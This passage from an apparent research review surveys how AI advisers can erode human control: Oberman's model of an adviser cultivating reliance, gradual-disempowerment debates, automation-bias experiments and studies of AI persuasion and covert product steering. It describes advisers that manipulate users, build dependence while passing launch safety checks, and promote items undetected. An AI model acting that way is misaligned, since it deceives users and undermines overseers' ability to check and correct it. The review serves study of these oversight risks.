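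If each session has a fixed length and reliance returns to zero when it ends, whether the best policy cultivates depends on the number of rounds. In a 15-round session, a cultivating message sent in the first round can bring gains in the 14 rounds that follow. With γ at 0.95, those gains add up to 0.097, which is less than the 0.1 lost by sending it, so the best policy never cultivates. A sixteenth round raises the total to 0.102, which is enough for the best policy to cultivate.

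With sixteen rounds, the adviser cultivates reliance only in its opening message, because the next message has just 14 rounds left, too few to make cultivation worthwhile. Reliance reaches 1 per cent. When the relationship never resets, the same adviser with the same reward raises reliance to 47 per cent. Testing this adviser only in short sessions would show nothing but helpful answers.

Oberman measures a person's power by what they can guarantee no matter what the adviser says. In his example, the person would always choose a hard, worthwhile task over an easy one if left alone. At 47 per cent reliance on the adviser, they can guarantee the worthwhile task only 53 per cent of the time. This holds even if a benevolent adviser always recommends the worthwhile task. The person then does as well as before, but couldn't prevent a worse outcome if the advice changed. The judge who signs whatever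 a tool recommends is in the same position, however good the tool is.

A safety check at launch doesn't help much. An inspector might certify that users initially ignore the adviser, and then confirm that no message shifts behaviour by more than users' level of reliance at the time. Every message would pass, even as reliance grew, because a message can only move the share of behaviour that already follows advice.

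### What a cap and a memory reset can do

Oberman compares two safeguards that the conversation can't loosen. One is a cap on ε, and a court could impose something like it by sending a fixed share of cases to judges who never see the score. A cap limits how much of their guarantee people can lose. If the best possible outcome is worth 1 per round, the most anyone could have is 1/(1 − γ), and the loss under a cap of size k is at most k/(1 − γ)². With a γ of 0.9 and a cap of 5 per cent, the loss is at most 5 out of a possible 10. So a cap that looks strict may still allow a large loss over a long relationship.

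A cap on reliance also doesn't undo what the advice has already caused. An adviser might keep recommending a step the user can't reverse, such as selling the family farm. If the user has a 5 per cent chance of complying in each round, there is a 92 per cent chance that the farm will be sold within 50 rounds, even if reliance never rises above the cap. The adviser still has a reason to build reliance up to the cap.

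The other safeguard is a reset, which wipes the memory of the relationship after a set number of rounds. If sessions are short enough, the adviser has no incentive to cultivate reliance. But a reset doesn't limit how far reliance could rise within a session. If each message could make a fifth of the remaining independent behaviour reliant on the adviser, reliance would reach 96 per cent by the fifteenth round. Neither a reset nor a cap can reverse a loss that has already happened, such as the loss of the farm.

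Wiping a system's memory also probably would not reset a person's reliance on it, because that reliance is the person's own habit. A driver who depends on an assistant for directions does not relearn the route when the assistant's history is deleted. Oberman allows for this by letting the starting level after a reset be above zero, and notes that it will be high for a trusting user.

He deliberately leaves several things out of the model. People's preferences don't change, so the adviser can't teach them to want something else. Their unaided skill doesn't decline, though he expects that it would in practice and that neither safeguard would stop it. People also either obey a message or disregard it, whereas a real driver might infer from an odd suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Changing preferences and declining skill would probably make matters worse for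 the user, while people who use advice to make their own plans would lose less than the model implies.

The model also simplifies by making reliance depend on how hard the adviser works to cultivate it, regardless of whether the advice is good. This leaves out the most obvious check on the process, which is that users may leave after bad advice. Helpful answers don't draw users in either, although the driver in the opening example came to rely on the assistant because it was right. The theorem therefore applies to advisers that seek approval and can plan ahead for it, and lends little support to the claim that good advice on its own leads to loss of control. The numbers are also only illustrative. If dependent users didn't give higher ratings, α would be zero and the adviser would never cultivate reliance.

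### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that even incremental progress in AI poses a substantial risk that people across whole societies will eventually lose their influence, without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power. The cause would be competition, with machines becoming a better option than people in nearly every role, including work, decision-making, art and even companionship.

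On this account, states and markets serve people partly because they need people's labour, and they would have less reason to do so once they stopped needing it. In government, politicians might ask AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law is, while remaining sovereign in name. Losses of control in one area would add to losses in another. For example, a public that no longer earned wages would have less political leverage, and a culture made largely by machines might encourage people to hand over still more control.

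In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a co-author, compares this to the fate of kings, who began with absolute power and ended up as figureheads with little freedom to act. The British government still does many things in the King's name. The comparison shows that titles can outlast power by centuries, but the English crown's loss of power was only partly gradual. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II fled the country.

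The most detailed reply, Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few people. If nobody earns wages, income still goes to whoever owns capital, and those owners can have AI systems invest it for them. Most people might lose their influence this way, but Davidson doesn't see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose theirs, since they are few, would have truthful advisers to warn them, and could coordinate. He guesses that a future where technical alignment is solved but all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

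Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions is bad. He argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that an aligned AI might get them more of what they want than they could get themselves. He adds that the process would be gradual, so people could study it and respond as it unfolded.

Much depends on whom the adviser serves. If a government's AI serves the president personally, the country is on its way to a dictatorship. If it serves the state as an institution, perhaps no official has real authority, and the people at the top merely approve the advice of a system that is working as intended. Davidson's reassurance is strongest in a world where everyone has an adviser that represents them. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* identifies this as the unresolved point, asking whether Kulveit and colleagues doubt that everyone would get such an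 adviser, or think that people would lose power even if everyone had one. The essay leans toward the second, more pessimistic answer, because it treats alignment as only the first phase, after which people would still have to keep effective control over systems that outcompete them in essentially every domain.

Jedlička objects that these scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. They leave out conflict and collective action, so society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This omission is serious where losses are visible, since people who lose their jobs tend to notice and can organise. It is less damaging to the argument about advice, where the loss is harder to see. A minister who has stopped reading the alternatives may feel better informed than before, and voters see the same minister announcing the same kinds of decision.

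### Chief executives "on paper"

In the April 2025 conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, described a world in which people are "CEOs on paper" but must let AI make all the decisions because every other company is doing the same. She asked Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, whether he thought the world was heading there.

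Narayanan said that it definitely was, but that he wasn't sure this was a safety risk. He compared it to the internet, without which no company today could compete. He argued that jobs are bundles of tasks, and that as AI takes over some of those tasks, running a company will come to mean doing whatever AI can't yet do. He expected this to take decades, and thought it was too early to plan for companies that AI runs entirely.

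He also doubted that running a company successfully is an ability an AI system could simply have, because success means having an edge over competitors, and they can use copies of the same AI. Cotra agreed that such abilities are relative, but argued that if everyone uses AI to run their companies, the standard rises and people who decline its advice can't keep up.

Both can be right. Suppose ten rival firms take their strategy from the same model. None gains an advantage over the others, but the first to stop may fall behind, so all ten continue. The internet comparison explains why they would depend on the model, but unlike an internet connection, the model also recommends decisions, such as which factory to close. The firms would also tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Sienicki and Sienicki mention this danger for essential institutions, whose failures may become correlated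 if they share models or decision processes. Whether this amounts to a safety risk depends partly on whether anyone at the firms could still recognise a bad strategy and act on a different one.

The deeper disagreement is about how fast control could shift and how much warning there would be. Cotra worries that AI companies will use their systems mainly to accelerate their own research, so that the handover happens inside those companies within a few years, before outsiders see much of it. She asked Narayanan to imagine that a clear view inside showed people rapidly coming to defer to AI systems across broad domains, with the systems working at the level of team leads, handling procurement and moving significant sums of money. Narayanan replied that this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed. He strongly supported the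 transparency needed to find out, although Cotra thought outsiders probably wouldn't get it.

To tell whether a system that only gives advice has gained control over a company's decisions, an outsider would need to know who chose the supplier, set the research agenda or approved the budget, and whether the person who signed had seriously considered any alternative to the system's recommendation. Figures on how much of the company's code AI writes would not settle the question, because engineers may still decide what to build and which changes to accept.

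## Laboratory experiments on following automated advice

In a laboratory, an experimenter can arrange to know what a person would have decided alone and what the right decision was. At a company or a court, nobody knows what the person who signed would have decided alone, and often nobody knows what the right decision was, so it is hard to establish whether that person seriously considered an alternative.

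### Planting an error

In the standard design, everyone makes the same decisions and the experimenter randomly chooses who also sees advice. The difference between the two groups is the influence of the advice. In a common variant, each person answers, sees the advice and answers again. For numerical answers, psychologists then measure how far the person moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer).

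Someone who guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, hears 160 and settles on 120 has given the advice a weight of one third.

When advice is correct, it is hard to tell who deferred to it. If a tool correctly labels a radar blip as a passenger plane and 95 of 100 people agree, most of them may have identified the plane themselves. Experimenters therefore make some of the advice wrong. Suppose the tool labels the same blip a bomber, and 45 of 100 people then call it a bomber, compared with 5 of 100 who work without the tool. The advice has misled about 40 people, even though they could see the evidence against it.

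Even so, not all of the 45 per cent who agreed with the wrong advice were deferring to it. Five of those people would have made the mistake anyway, and others may have weighed a bad argument carefully and found it convincing. Experiments with doctors show the same gap between agreement and influence. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, found agreement with AI systems of up to 81 per cent but widely varying effects on the quality of decisions.

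### Silence and false instructions in a simulated cockpit

Much of the early work concerned aircraft. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with instruments that were always accurate. Half of the students also had a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable, but it occasionally failed to report a problem or recommended an action that the instruments contradicted.

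An omission error is missing an event because the computer did not announce it, and a commission error is following a wrong recommendation. Students with the computer missed roughly 40 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students who had only the instruments missed about 3 per cent of the same events. Students with the computer also followed about two thirds of its wrong recommendations. The two-thirds figure has no comparison group, because students without the computer had no wrong recommendations to follow.

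Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the results as a warning about cockpit design, although the participants were 80 student volunteers on a basic simulator. *Automation*, a research report from the same programme, adds that people with the aid did modestly better on the events it handled correctly. An airline would therefore have to weigh many small gains against a few serious misses.

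Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and attributed such errors mainly to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks pay less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling, so complacency appears chiefly when other work competes for their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice did not cure it. Their explanation offers a psychological reason for behavior that Aghion and Tirole treat as an overloaded boss's calculated choice.

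### Aversion and appreciation

Other experiments seem to show people relying too little on automated advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on forecasts made by either a statistical model or a human, for example about how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, including some errors, were less willing to bet on it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Yet in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore gave people the same numerical advice under different labels, and people moved their own estimates further toward it when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

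The two findings are compatible because the experiments differed in what participants had seen and what they were choosing between. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants became less willing to use a model after seeing it make mistakes, whereas Logg and colleagues' participants usually had not seen how well the algorithm performed. The preference for algorithms also weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of a stranger's. National security professionals, who had more reason to trust themselves, gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and this made them less accurate.

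*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows both patterns. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser that argued for an assigned answer. The adviser was either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant, and after each conversation participants learned the correct answer. They trusted the model more at first. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, they adopted the model's answer 83 per cent of the time and the human's 50 per cent of the time. The adviser's record also mattered far more when the adviser was the model. When they disagreed on the last question, participants adopted the model's answer 90 per cent of the time if it had always been right before, and 55 per cent of the time if it had been wrong half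 the time. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 per cent.

The initial gap probably reflects more than a preference for AI advice. Nobody told participants whether their adviser was human, and those with a human adviser guessed "AI" about half the time. The model's messages were also roughly four times as long as the humans', so participants were comparing more detailed arguments with less detailed ones.

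How readily people follow automated advice also varies with their knowledge of AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with recommendations from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If knowledge causes this pattern, a short introductory course could lead a wary official to trust AI too much. But Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew rather than assigning some of them to learn about AI, so the pattern may reflect other differences between people who seek out AI and those who don't.

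Whether people follow a recommendation can also depend on its content. In *Human-AI interactions in public sector decision making*, participants overrode algorithmic advice that the evidence contradicted, but selectively followed advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. An average rate of deference would hide this pattern, because the same person can be sceptical of the advice in one case and follow it in the next.

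### "Cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their three experiments had a total of 1,372 participants and used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

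In the first experiment, 238 people could consult ChatGPT in a chat window beside each puzzle, while 121 worked without it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and confidently argue for a tempting wrong answer to the rest. The people with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time if it was wrong.

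The 80 per cent figure measures how often people who consulted the chatbot agreed with it, but the chatbot changed far fewer of their answers. Out of every 100 puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, people consulted it on about 53 and followed it on about 42. They got 31.5 of the 100 right, compared with 45.8 for people who had no chatbot. The wrong advice therefore led to about 14 more wrong answers, a third of the 42. Many of the others would probably have been wrong anyway, because the chatbot recommended the mistake that people tend to make unaided.

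Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, and this confidence did not reliably fall as they received more wrong advice. This matters for oversight because a person who feels sure has little reason to ask for a second opinion. People who said they trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed it less often.

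The label "surrender" goes somewhat beyond the data, which include participants' answers but not their reasoning. The chatbot gave a short rationale with each answer, so some people may have read it, checked it badly and agreed. That would still be a failure of oversight, but making people think for longer might not fix it.

In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate but did not make them noticeably more willing to follow wrong advice. They followed it 72 per cent of the time under the limit and 75 per cent without it. In the third, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected wrong advice about twice as often as the others did. But pay and feedback also improved what people could do alone:

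| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected, when people consulted the chatbot | 20% | 42% |
| Correct answers without the chatbot | 42% | 64% |
| Correct answers when the chatbot was wrong | 31% | 46% |
| Correct answers lost to wrong advice | 12 points | 19 points |

The incentives improved the override rate considerably, cutting the share of wrong advice that people followed from 80 to 58 per cent. There is no sign that they reduced influence, which rose from 12 to 19 points, though that increase could easily be chance because each participant answered only one puzzle without the chatbot. People who try harder catch more of an adviser's mistakes, but they also have more correct answers of their own to lose.

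### Losing the option of "I don't know"

When a puzzle has a tempting wrong answer, it is unclear how many people would have made the chatbot's mistake without its advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, largely avoided this problem by asking about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. The language model they used got almost all of these questions wrong, and few people would have come up with its invented answers on their own. The five experiments had 3,132 participants, who could always decline to answer.

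In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In a replication with prerecorded wrong answers, the rates were 44 and 3 per cent. Across the later experiments, among people with no money at stake, access to AI cut correct answers from 27.5 to 9.2 per cent. People had therefore given up answers they knew or could have guessed, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. Where Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

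Whether participants asked for the advice made little difference. In the last experiment it appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, and the share of questions that participants declined to answer still fell from 35 per cent to 1 per cent. Officials may be affected by a system's advice in much the same way whether or not they meant to consult it.

Marcoccia and colleagues also paid some people 10 cents for a correct answer and took 10 cents for a wrong one. In the experiment that reminded people of these stakes before every question, those who could consult the AI did so on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Their share of correct answers rose from 11 to 16 per cent, and the share of questions they declined to answer rose from 2 to 8 per cent. People who faced the same stakes without AI declined 41 per cent.

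These results contrast with older research on advice, in which, as Marcoccia and colleagues note, people typically move only about a third of the way toward an adviser's estimate. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes a new study in which people still used good advice less than they could have. One likely reason for the difference is that someone with no idea what colour the turtle is has no estimate of their own to defend.

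Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following advice that was nearly always wrong can't be sensible delegation. But their participants didn't know it was wrong, and someone whose usual assistant answers most factual questions correctly could reasonably expect the same in the experiment. The rise in confidence on questions that participants could not check is harder to defend.

### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

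The other three experiments by Jones and colleagues tested whether experience corrects misplaced trust, using OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the adviser. In the third, the adviser was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all of them. It then argued against the correct answer that the participant had been most confident in. Average confidence in that answer was 95 per cent, so Jones and colleagues estimated that only about 3 per cent of people would have switched by chance.

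When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser with a perfect record talked 67 per cent of them out of their correct answer, while the adviser that had been wrong four times in a row did so with 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent respectively, a difference small enough to be chance.

Feedback of this kind is rare outside a laboratory. A judge who detains someone on a tool's advice never learns whether that person would have come back to court. The boss in Aghion and Tirole's model has the same difficulty with the projects she does not study.

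In Oberman's model, reliance can start at zero and build up through cultivation, but trust in these experiments was high from the first conversation, and when it changed, it mostly fell. Five short conversations can't show what happens over a year, but they suggest that an adviser may not need to cultivate much reliance before it can influence someone.

Participants who got feedback recognised that an adviser was unreliable, but not why. In the first experiment, they rated the adviser that was always wrong about as likely to be making honest errors as to be following instructions to mislead them, though it had in fact been instructed to mislead them. Someone overseeing a misaligned system would need to tell these explanations apart, because giving the system better information would fix only honest errors.

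A conversation persuaded people 42 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for a single line stating the supposedly correct answer. The adviser's reliability mattered in both cases, so people can learn whether to rely on an adviser without forming any relationship with it.

### Telling and flagging

In *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration* (2025), Poulidis, Ge and colleagues studied how good advice affects the decisions that come after it, which experiments with planted errors can't show. About 300 chess players from 55 countries took part, 36 of whom held master titles. The advice was highly accurate because it came from chess software, which is far stronger than any human. At certain critical moments, the software either showed a player the best move or only warned that the position was important. In some games players had no help.

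Showing players the move improved that move the most, but they then made more mistakes and took longer to decide on later moves. The software's move had left them in a position they had not planned for and did not fully understand. A warning improved the immediate move less, but later moves were stronger. Both kinds of help were better than none. Expert players got more than 70 per cent of the benefit of being shown the move from the warning alone, while weaker players often needed the move itself.

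A record of which recommendations the players followed would miss part of this influence, because the later moves came without recommendations. An executive who adopts a system's plan to enter a new market may face the same problem a month later, when a supplier fails and the plan does not cover it. The practical choice may then be to ask the system again.

### Advice that uses the reader's own reasons

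People may judge an adviser by its reasons as well as its recommendation. To separate the two, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed them replies from three chatbots to eight everyday dilemmas with no correct answer. One chatbot recommended the option that the person's values favoured and gave those values as the reason. Another recommended the same option for reasons the person cared less about. The third appealed to the person's own values but recommended the opposite option. For example, it might tell a devoted parent to take a promotion that means less time at home, because the extra money is a way of caring for the children.

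When asked which chatbot they would consult, people chose this last one 40 per cent of the time, compared with 31 and 29 per cent for the other two. They may have wanted a fresh perspective from someone who understood them. An adviser trying to steer people could exploit that preference by presenting its own goal in the user's terms. But Park and colleagues recorded only which adviser people preferred, so we don't know whether the advice would have changed what they did.

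When considering new tasks, people declined to consult any of the chatbots 12 per cent of the time, but refused to let any act for them 38 per cent of the time. Many people who would not give a system formal authority are therefore still willing to hear its advice.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Experiments on advice also compare the performance of a person using AI, the person alone and the AI alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) describes Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' distinction between augmentation, where the person does better with AI than without it, and synergy, where the two together also beat the AI alone. If a person alone is right 70 per cent of the time, the AI 90 per cent and the pair 85 per cent, there is augmentation without synergy, and the person would have done better to follow every recommendation.

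In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. Combining people and AI tended to help when people alone were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

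Such losses can come from accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice, so they do not measure deference. They can still weaken human control, because an employer who sees that staff make a tool's results worse by overriding it has a reason to discourage overrides, even if overrides are the only check on the tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, treats automation bias as a risk to human autonomy but describes the evidence as early.

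### Small stakes, untrained people and frequent errors

Few of these participants had much at stake. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, payments of 10 or 20 cents made people somewhat more careful, so a pilot or a judge might be more careful still. But unlike a judge, the people who earned those payments also learned immediately whether they were right.

Most participants were students or volunteers recruited online, with no training in the task and no experience with the tool. Professionals have knowledge that can expose a bad recommendation, and Logg and colleagues' security experts were, if anything, too dismissive of advice. But Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency among experts too. Experiments with doctors test more directly whether expertise protects people from following bad advice.

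The experiments also exaggerate the harm deference does in an average case, because planted errors are far more common than the errors of a tool that a hospital or court would keep using. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first experiment was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it got about 51 per cent of the puzzles right, compared with 46 per cent for people without it. If people responded to right and wrong answers the same way however reliable the chatbot was, access would have improved their results as long as it was right more than 36 per cent of the time. With a tool that is right 95 per cent of the time, following all of its advice may be a busy person's best policy.

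The experiments may also understate how often people follow bad automated advice. A participant who sees several absurd recommendations in ten minutes may become suspicious, but someone using a tool that errs once in 200 cases gets almost no practice at catching mistakes. Measuring how people respond to errors that rare would take thousands of decisions, and most of these experiments asked each participant for fewer than ten.

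## Experiments on persuasive and selective advice

In these laboratory studies, experimenters arranged for the chatbots to give wrong answers, and the chatbots gained nothing when people believed them. A misaligned adviser would choose its words to serve a goal of its own. To steer the people who oversee it, it would need such a goal, an advantage over them in knowledge or persuasion, and overseers who cannot check what it says. Economic models of advice suggest that it needs all three at once, because an adviser who wants the same thing as his listener has no reason to mislead her, and he will find it hard to mislead her if she already knows the facts or can look them up. Experimenters have mostly tested these conditions separately, usually by instructing a model to favor one side.

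### What makes a language model persuasive

Most of the evidence on persuasion concerns politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. People rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a language model instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, their opinions moved by an average of 9.4 points. With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the estimated shift was 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who were initially opposed.

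Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. They had a chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This method doesn't require giving the chatbot a goal. A vendor that kept selecting replies that led customers to accept its recommendations would be doing something similar, perhaps without thinking of it as persuasion.

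Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less than many people had feared. The best-known evidence that tailoring works comes from a 2025 experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West, summarised in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), in which 900 participants debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent and the two debaters were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one 64.4 per cent of the time. The study's other headline figure, an 81 per cent increase in the odds, is equivalent, because 64.4 to 35.6 is about 1.81 to 1. But the humans in that comparison had no personal information, so the result combines the effect of personalisation with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a person. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with and without personal information, and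 found that it added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1.

Presenting many facts worked best. Models instructed to present information moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than the instruction just to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

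Many of these factual claims were wrong. About 81 per cent of all claims were accurate, but the accuracy of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78 per cent to 62 per cent when it was told to provide information. In the most persuasive set-ups, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and got 30 per cent of them wrong. That is between six and seven false claims, compared with about one in the average conversation. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, because telling a model to invent evidence made it less accurate without making it more persuasive. An adviser with plenty of true facts supporting one side would therefore have little need to lie.

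### Against champion debaters

A model that shifts opinions by nine points may still be no more persuasive than a good human advocate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared human persuaders with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in 18,978 conversations. The humans included world champion debaters and canvassers who had held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best human persuaders could win £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

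| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 16 hours of paid research and a coaching tool | 9.7 |
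| AI systems | Instructions to argue with facts | about 13 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and used more facts, but the AI stayed about four points ahead. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the average for AI.

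The AI's lead came from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from 37 to 12 and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An office could impose the same limit on an AI adviser, as a mild version of the low-bandwidth oracle. But the adviser would still be about as persuasive as a coached debating champion, who moves people by almost ten points.

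The recipients were poor judges of accuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 is perfect) with whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

### From opinions to signatures

An overseer's opinion matters mainly because it affects what she signs. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, using their own names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

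The models that changed opinions most did not get the most petition signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. Presenting information about the issue, the best way to change minds, was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. This may be because opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

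This makes steering look easier than the opinion studies suggest. A misaligned adviser could look for an official who already leaned its way and had been putting off the decision, rather than try to convert a sceptical one. It also means that a system that is very good at getting signatures could pass a safety test that measures only changes of opinion.

### Two predictions about human limits

Kapoor and Narayanan expected AI not to do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They repeated both predictions in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they argued that human ability is not fixed by biology, since people improve as their tools, including AI, improve. Both tasks matter for oversight because an adviser that could do neither better than the people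 around it would have little ability to steer them.

The broader expectation that trained humans would keep up with AI at persuasion has failed, at least in text. The narrower prediction about self-interest remains largely untested. The closest test is the last of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with professional persuaders. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. Donating costs people money, but many donors would say it was what they wanted to do with it. A proper test would try to persuade people to accept something plainly worse for themselves, such as a more expensive loan when a cheaper one was available, but few ethics committees would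 approve it with real money at stake.

The forecasting prediction still holds as they worded it, but only just. Since 2024, the forecasting platform Metaculus has compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems, on a scale where zero means they did equally well. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the AI team was 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 behind in spring 2026 and 0.26 behind in the summer. The summer gap could easily be due to chance. Individual professionals still took the first four places. A team of all 274 AI systems did much worse than a team of the best ten, so someone who relies on AI forecasts needs to know which systems are good.

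In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute has to extrapolate from them. *Not So Fast*, from the superforecasters' own firm, Good Judgment, objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed set of human forecasts. That is a fair objection to the word "parity", but the Metaculus teams answered the same questions in the same season and finished almost level. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says that language models are now close to the best human forecasters, after arguing a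 year earlier that they could not compete. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the scores support the change of view.

Comparing an AI adviser with a team of ten professionals may overstate how well people can oversee its advice. A minister who asks a chatbot whether a ceasefire will hold seldom has such a team to check the answer against. An adviser that only matches the professionals probably still forecasts better than most of the people it advises, which gives it the knowledge advantage that the economic models assume.

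### Choosing what to recommend

An adviser can also steer people without arguing for anything in particular, by choosing which options to mention and how to describe them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", and in some groups the chatbot had instructions to steer readers toward them.

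Choosing the sponsored books at random makes influence unusually easy to calculate. They were on average no better or worse than the others, so about 20 per cent of people would have picked one anyway. With the search page, which placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 per cent of people picked one. The share was 26.8 per cent with a chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally, and 61.2 per cent when the chatbot actively promoted them. Compared with the 20 per cent baseline, active promotion changed roughly 41 choices in every 100.

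Only 22 per cent of that last group said afterwards that they had noticed any bias. In another group, Salvi and colleagues warned people in advance and labelled the sponsored books, and 55.5 per cent still chose one, a reduction small enough to be due to chance. A customer can learn from the label that the chatbot has an interest in selling a book, but not which better book it never mentioned.

Instructing the chatbot to promote the books without being noticed reduced the share of people who reported any bias to 15 per cent, but it also reduced the share who chose a sponsored book to 40.7 per cent. Covert promotion therefore changed about 21 choices in 100, half as many as open promotion. An adviser that has to avoid suspicion loses some of its influence, so there is reason to stay suspicious even when nobody detects any bias.

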